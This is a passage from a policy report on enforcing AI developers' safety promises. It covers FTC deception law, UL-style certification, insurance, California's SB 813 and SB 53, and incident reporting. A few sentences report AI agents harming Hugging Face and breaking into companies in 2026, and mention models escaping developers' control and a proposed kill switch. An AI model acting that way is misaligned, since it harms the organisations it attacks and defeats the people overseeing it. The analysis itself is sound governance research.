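- the company said something, or left something out, in a way that was likely to mislead customers;
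- customers who acted reasonably would have been misled;
- the point was material, which means it was likely to affect what customers chose to do.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

The Digital Advertising Alliance, an American industry programme, relies on this law. Advertising associations published rules for targeted online advertising in 2009 and created the Alliance to run them. Participating companies show a small blue icon beside their advertisements that links to a page where people can opt out of targeting. A watchdog within the Better Business Bureau's national organisation investigates complaints and also checks companies on its own initiative.

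Suppose an advertising company says on its website that it follows the Alliance's rules, but a fault in its software makes it resume tracking people ten days after they opt out. The watchdog can discover this by opting out on a test computer and recording what the company does. The watchdog then writes to the company, which would normally fix the fault, and publishes a decision. If the company refuses to cooperate, the watchdog can refer the case to the FTC.

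The FTC would then have most of what it needed for a case. The website shows what the company claimed, and the test shows the claim was false. A reasonable person would expect an opt-out to last longer than ten days, or at least a warning that it would not. The claim is material because people who clicked the button plainly cared about tracking. If the company had never said it followed the rules, the FTC would have a much weaker case for identical tracking.

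The FTC used this approach against Google in 2012. Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that their default settings would block its tracking cookies, but it placed them anyway. The complaint also cited Google's claim to follow the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, another industry body. Google paid $22.5 million, about four hours of its revenue that year, without admitting that it had broken the law. This was then the FTC's largest penalty for violating one of its orders.

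Google paid even that much only because it was already under an FTC order from an earlier privacy case. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement of this kind. Instead, it usually obtains a 20-year order, and each later violation can cost the company more than $50,000. State attorneys general enforce similar laws, and some can seek penalties for a first violation.

The FTC would find it hard to disprove an AI developer's claim that it is "committed to safety." But if the developer says that an outside evaluator tests every model for cyberattack abilities before release, releasing one untested model makes the statement false. The FTC would also have to show that the claim mattered to customers. It would have good evidence if a bank had chosen a model partly because of the testing, but probably not if a teenager had used it for homework.

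Changing a promise openly is usually safe. Anthropic announced its new policy, so customers who read it knew that the old pledge was gone. The FTC would have had a better case if Anthropic had quietly stopped following the pledge while leaving it on its website. The White House milestones are harder to classify, because the White House announced them and the companies may not have repeated them to customers.

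An industry body could remove much of this uncertainty by requiring members to publish the same few precise claims and to correct them within days if they stopped being true. It would need an equivalent of the test computer, such as an auditor with access to the developer's records. The law would still do little for outsiders like Hugging Face, which was harmed by OpenAI's agents but had not relied on anything OpenAI told its customers.

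### How Underwriters Laboratories got its power

Fire insurers funded much of the early work of Underwriters Laboratories (UL) because they had to pay when faulty wiring burned down a building. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, had inspected electrical installations at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893 and founded UL the following year. It tested products and listed the ones that passed, but manufacturers had no duty to submit anything.

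Insurers made UL's tests matter commercially by treating buildings with untested equipment as worse risks. Cities then adopted electrical codes, and their inspectors came to accept a UL listing as evidence that equipment was safe. An electrician who installed an unlisted part risked having to tear it out. Retailers preferred labelled goods because they did not want to be held responsible for a fire. By then a manufacturer could still legally refuse the tests, but it would have struggled to find anyone to sell or install its products.

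After a product passes, UL's inspectors also visit factories unannounced to check that the goods still match the samples it tested. If they don't, UL can withdraw the label. It loses little revenue by withdrawing the label from one product, since it has thousands of other customers.

Fires were common enough in the 1890s that insurers could soon see which equipment caused them. Insurers today have no comparable record of disasters caused by frontier AI. A developer can also change a model's behaviour overnight, whereas a toaster stays the same after it leaves the factory, so a label for AI models would have to expire quickly or depend on continuing access to the developer.

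### When insurers make companies safer

According to Trout, insurance can encourage carelessness, but it is most likely to reduce harm when companies would otherwise take too little care. Companies may take too little care because competitors are pressing them, because managers underestimate rare disasters, or because the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Lawyers call a company in that last position judgment-proof, since a court can't make it pay money it doesn't have.

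Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $10 million. A precaution that costs $20 million a year and halves the risk would cut the expected damage by $50 million but the developer's expected loss by only $5 million, so the developer won't pay for it.

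If the law made the developer insure the first $50 billion of damage, a fair premium would be about $50 million. An insurer that checked that the developer had taken the precaution could halve the premium, which would save the developer $25 million and make the precaution worth buying. If the insurer charged every developer the same premium without checking, the precaution would not lower the developer's premium, so insurance would do very little to encourage it.

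So the insurer has to know which precautions work, see whether the developer takes them and change the price accordingly. Competition can prevent this if insurers win customers by asking fewer questions. Trout thinks the kind of insurer matters too, because one that specialises in a single industry can afford to hire experts in it, and the members of a mutual insurer, like the nuclear utilities, don't want to pay for one another's mistakes.

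Trout concludes that frontier AI is a promising case for insurance but that governments would need to intervene. One option he discusses is requiring developers to insure against catastrophes while leaving routine losses to the ordinary market. A developer could not meet this requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that it owns and that covers only its owner. A captive would keep the risk within the developer's own finances and would be unlikely to cancel its owner's policy.

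Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in this conclusion. His argument still allows for many ways insurance could fail. For example, if courts decide that a developer is not responsible for what its customers do with a model, the developer has less liability to insure and the insurer has less reason to inspect it.

### What AI insurers offer now

Some large insurers have been trying to avoid covering AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some business policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

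Ordinary insurance works because insurers can price a steady stream of small claims, and most policyholders' houses don't burn down at once. But if thousands of businesses build their products on the same AI model, one fault could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

Other insurers sell AI coverage. The large German insurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla began selling a similar policy through Lloyd's of London in 2025. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with audits against its own standard. These products are mainly for businesses that sell or use AI tools, and would cover little of the cost of a catastrophe.

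Frontier AI developers seem to have had little insurance cover relative to their possible losses. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

When an insurer excludes AI from a policy, the company bears more of its own losses, which should make it somewhat more careful. But an insurer that has excluded AI altogether has no reason to demand an audit, or to ask whether a developer belongs to the Frontier Model Forum or has a certificate from the planned Authority. The Authority could help bring insurers back by collecting comparable data on incidents, since insurers cannot easily set a price without it.

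### Certification in exchange for protection in court

A government could also reward certification by protecting a certified developer from lawsuits. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House, made the best-known proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorise and oversee private bodies that set standards and certify developers. Developers that chose to take part would not be liable under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, when customers misused their models.

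Ball's proposal would let a private body offer developers liability protection that they could not arrange for themselves. A developer that lost its certificate would also lose this protection, so the body would not need to fine or expel anyone. There is also a fair argument for protecting developers from some claims. A developer cannot foresee everything a criminal might do with a general-purpose model, and courts in different states might reach contradictory decisions about what it should have done.

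The main objection is that legal protection weakens a developer's incentive to prevent harm. Once certified, the developer gains nothing in court from precautions the certifier did not require. This matters because the developer usually knows more than the certifier about how its model might fail.

California considered several versions of this bargain in Senate Bill 813. The March 2025 version would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The attorney general would have designated the certifying bodies.

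The legislature then weakened the protection in steps, according to the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In May 2025 it replaced the immunity with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would have assumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. An amendment in January 2026 removed the presumption too. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Under the final version, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm.

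Suppose a developer without a certificate expects to pay $100 million a year in claims. An extra precaution, which the certifier does not require, would cost $20 million and prevent 30 per cent of the harm. The table shows what each version would have done in this case. The share of claims that a certified developer still pays in each row is an assumption.

| Effect of the certificate in court | Claims the developer still pays | Value of the certificate | Saving from the extra precaution |
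|---|---|---|---|
| Complete immunity | None | $100 million | Nothing |
| Presumption of reasonable care | Half | $50 million | $15 million |
| Relevant evidence | Nine-tenths | $10 million | $27 million |

The developer saves enough to pay for the precaution only in the last row. But $10 million may not be enough to persuade it to accept a demanding audit. Stronger protection gives the certifier more power over developers and makes the public more dependent on the certifier to anticipate every risk.

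A legislature could reduce this problem by denying protection to a developer that hid a danger from its auditor. The developer would then have a reason to tell the auditor about known risks, including those that the standard tests did not cover. Courts would have to decide what the developer had known and when, which would be expensive, but they make such judgments in ordinary negligence cases.

### What California's law does

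SB 813 requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in judging AI risks. The agency can suspend or end a designation for reasons including a conflict of interest, a misleading report or poor cybersecurity. An auditor may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

California's law expressly states that companies do not need an audit to develop or operate AI there, and that failing to follow one of its standards does not by itself create liability. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests that courts may treat an audit as a point in the company's favour, but describes the provision's exact meaning as unclear. An audit could also hurt the company. If the company ignored an auditor's warning about a fault that later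 injured someone, the injured person's lawyer would want to show the jury that warning.

A companion law, AB 1405, covers a much wider group of auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law will have to register with the state. An auditor may not check its own earlier work, or send someone who was responsible for the same matter at the audited company within the past year. The state can remove an auditor from the register, which would be a heavier penalty for dishonesty than bad publicity.

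These laws could help a private standards body. The agency must consider existing standards, including private ones, when deciding what to expect of auditors. It must also let companies reuse suitable earlier audits where practicable. If the planned Authority wrote good standards, California could adopt parts of them, and a developer that had followed them could cite that in court.

On 18 September, Newsom signed an order that brought some deadlines forward and asked experts to consider stronger measures, according to Mondaq. The agency had until 16 November to send him recommendations on placing verifiers inside frontier companies and on a government-verified "kill switch" for their models. The recommendations are not binding, but they give developers a reason to negotiate voluntary access on terms they can accept before the state imposes its own.

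### Duties to report and to accept audits

The law already requires many developers to report some incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, or SB 53, requires certain developers to publish their safety frameworks, report specified critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. A developer normally has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

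SB 53 also makes voluntary promises easier to enforce. A large developer that fails to follow its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Unlike the FTC, the state doesn't have to show that a customer relied on the framework. A developer can still change its framework, but it has to publish the new version within 30 days and justify any material change.

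| Place | Reporting duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California | Normally 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours after learning of a safety incident | $1 million at first, $3 million for later violations |
| European Union | Serious incidents "without undue delay" | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

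For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty would be $600 million in Europe and $1 million in California. The Californian penalty is small compared with the cost of delaying a major release. It might still influence a developer that wants to avoid an official finding that it broke a public promise, since customers and injured people could use that finding too.

In Europe, a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the general duty to report serious incidents. A developer that signs its safety chapter agrees to make a first report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. Developers that sign can rely on the code to show regulators that they comply with the law. A developer that refuses to sign has to show this another way, which may take more work and invite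 more questions.

This gives companies a practical reason to join a voluntary scheme, because it offers a cheaper and more predictable way to fulfil a duty they already have. An AI body could do something similar with a single incident form that California, New York and the European Union all accepted. Members would prepare one report instead of three, and the body would receive information they might otherwise have kept to themselves.

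But reporting laws can miss serious events. Newsom's order asked experts whether California should extend its reporting duty to cases where a developer loses control of a model. In 2026, several developers had incidents in which an AI agent broke into a company without injuring anyone. The present law might not cover such incidents, but a voluntary body could collect them now.

Illinois will go beyond reporting and require audits from 2028. Developers will then have to pay for an audit anyway, so joining a scheme that provides one will add much less to their costs. In the simple model of a member's decision to comply, this lower extra cost means a body can keep members without offering them a very valuable service. But the body would have to make its audits stricter than the legal minimum, or membership would add nothing.

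### What large customers and cloud providers require

Large customers already require certificates from their suppliers. Businesses often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant examines how the supplier protects data. American government agencies can generally use only cloud services that have passed FedRAMP, a federal security programme that relies heavily on accredited outside assessors. An AI developer that wants these customers has to meet their security requirements.

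These checks mainly concern the customer's data. A supplier can pass them even if its model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, because no one is required to ask about that risk. The checks do show that developers will agree to an audit when a sale depends on it.

Hall wants cloud providers and large customers to enforce frontier safety standards by requiring a certificate from an independent AI body. None of the large cloud providers appears to require one before hosting a frontier model. Their own commitments are also patchy. Google signed the White House accord but not the Paris call, Microsoft did the reverse, and Amazon signed neither.

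A cloud provider that refused a popular model could lose a lot of money, and might gain little if its customers moved to a competitor that still offered it. It would have more reason to ask for a certificate if a court could hold it partly responsible for harm, or if its insurer wanted one. A hospital or bank, by contrast, already answers to a regulator and can choose among several models for many tasks.

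If customers that make up 5 per cent of a developer's $20 billion in annual sales decided to buy only certified models, the developer could lose up to $1 billion a year, a thousand times California's maximum penalty for a single violation. If only half of them switched, it could still lose $500 million. Each customer can add the requirement to its own contract at renewal, so customers need no agreement with one another that might break antitrust law.

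The federal government would probably be the most effective customer to start with. If a federal contract required an independent safety audit, the developer would have to state that it had obtained one before it could be paid. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes that statement falsely can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The accord's six signatories have already promised the White House that they will hire auditors, so making federal payment depend on the auditor's report would add little to what they have already offered.
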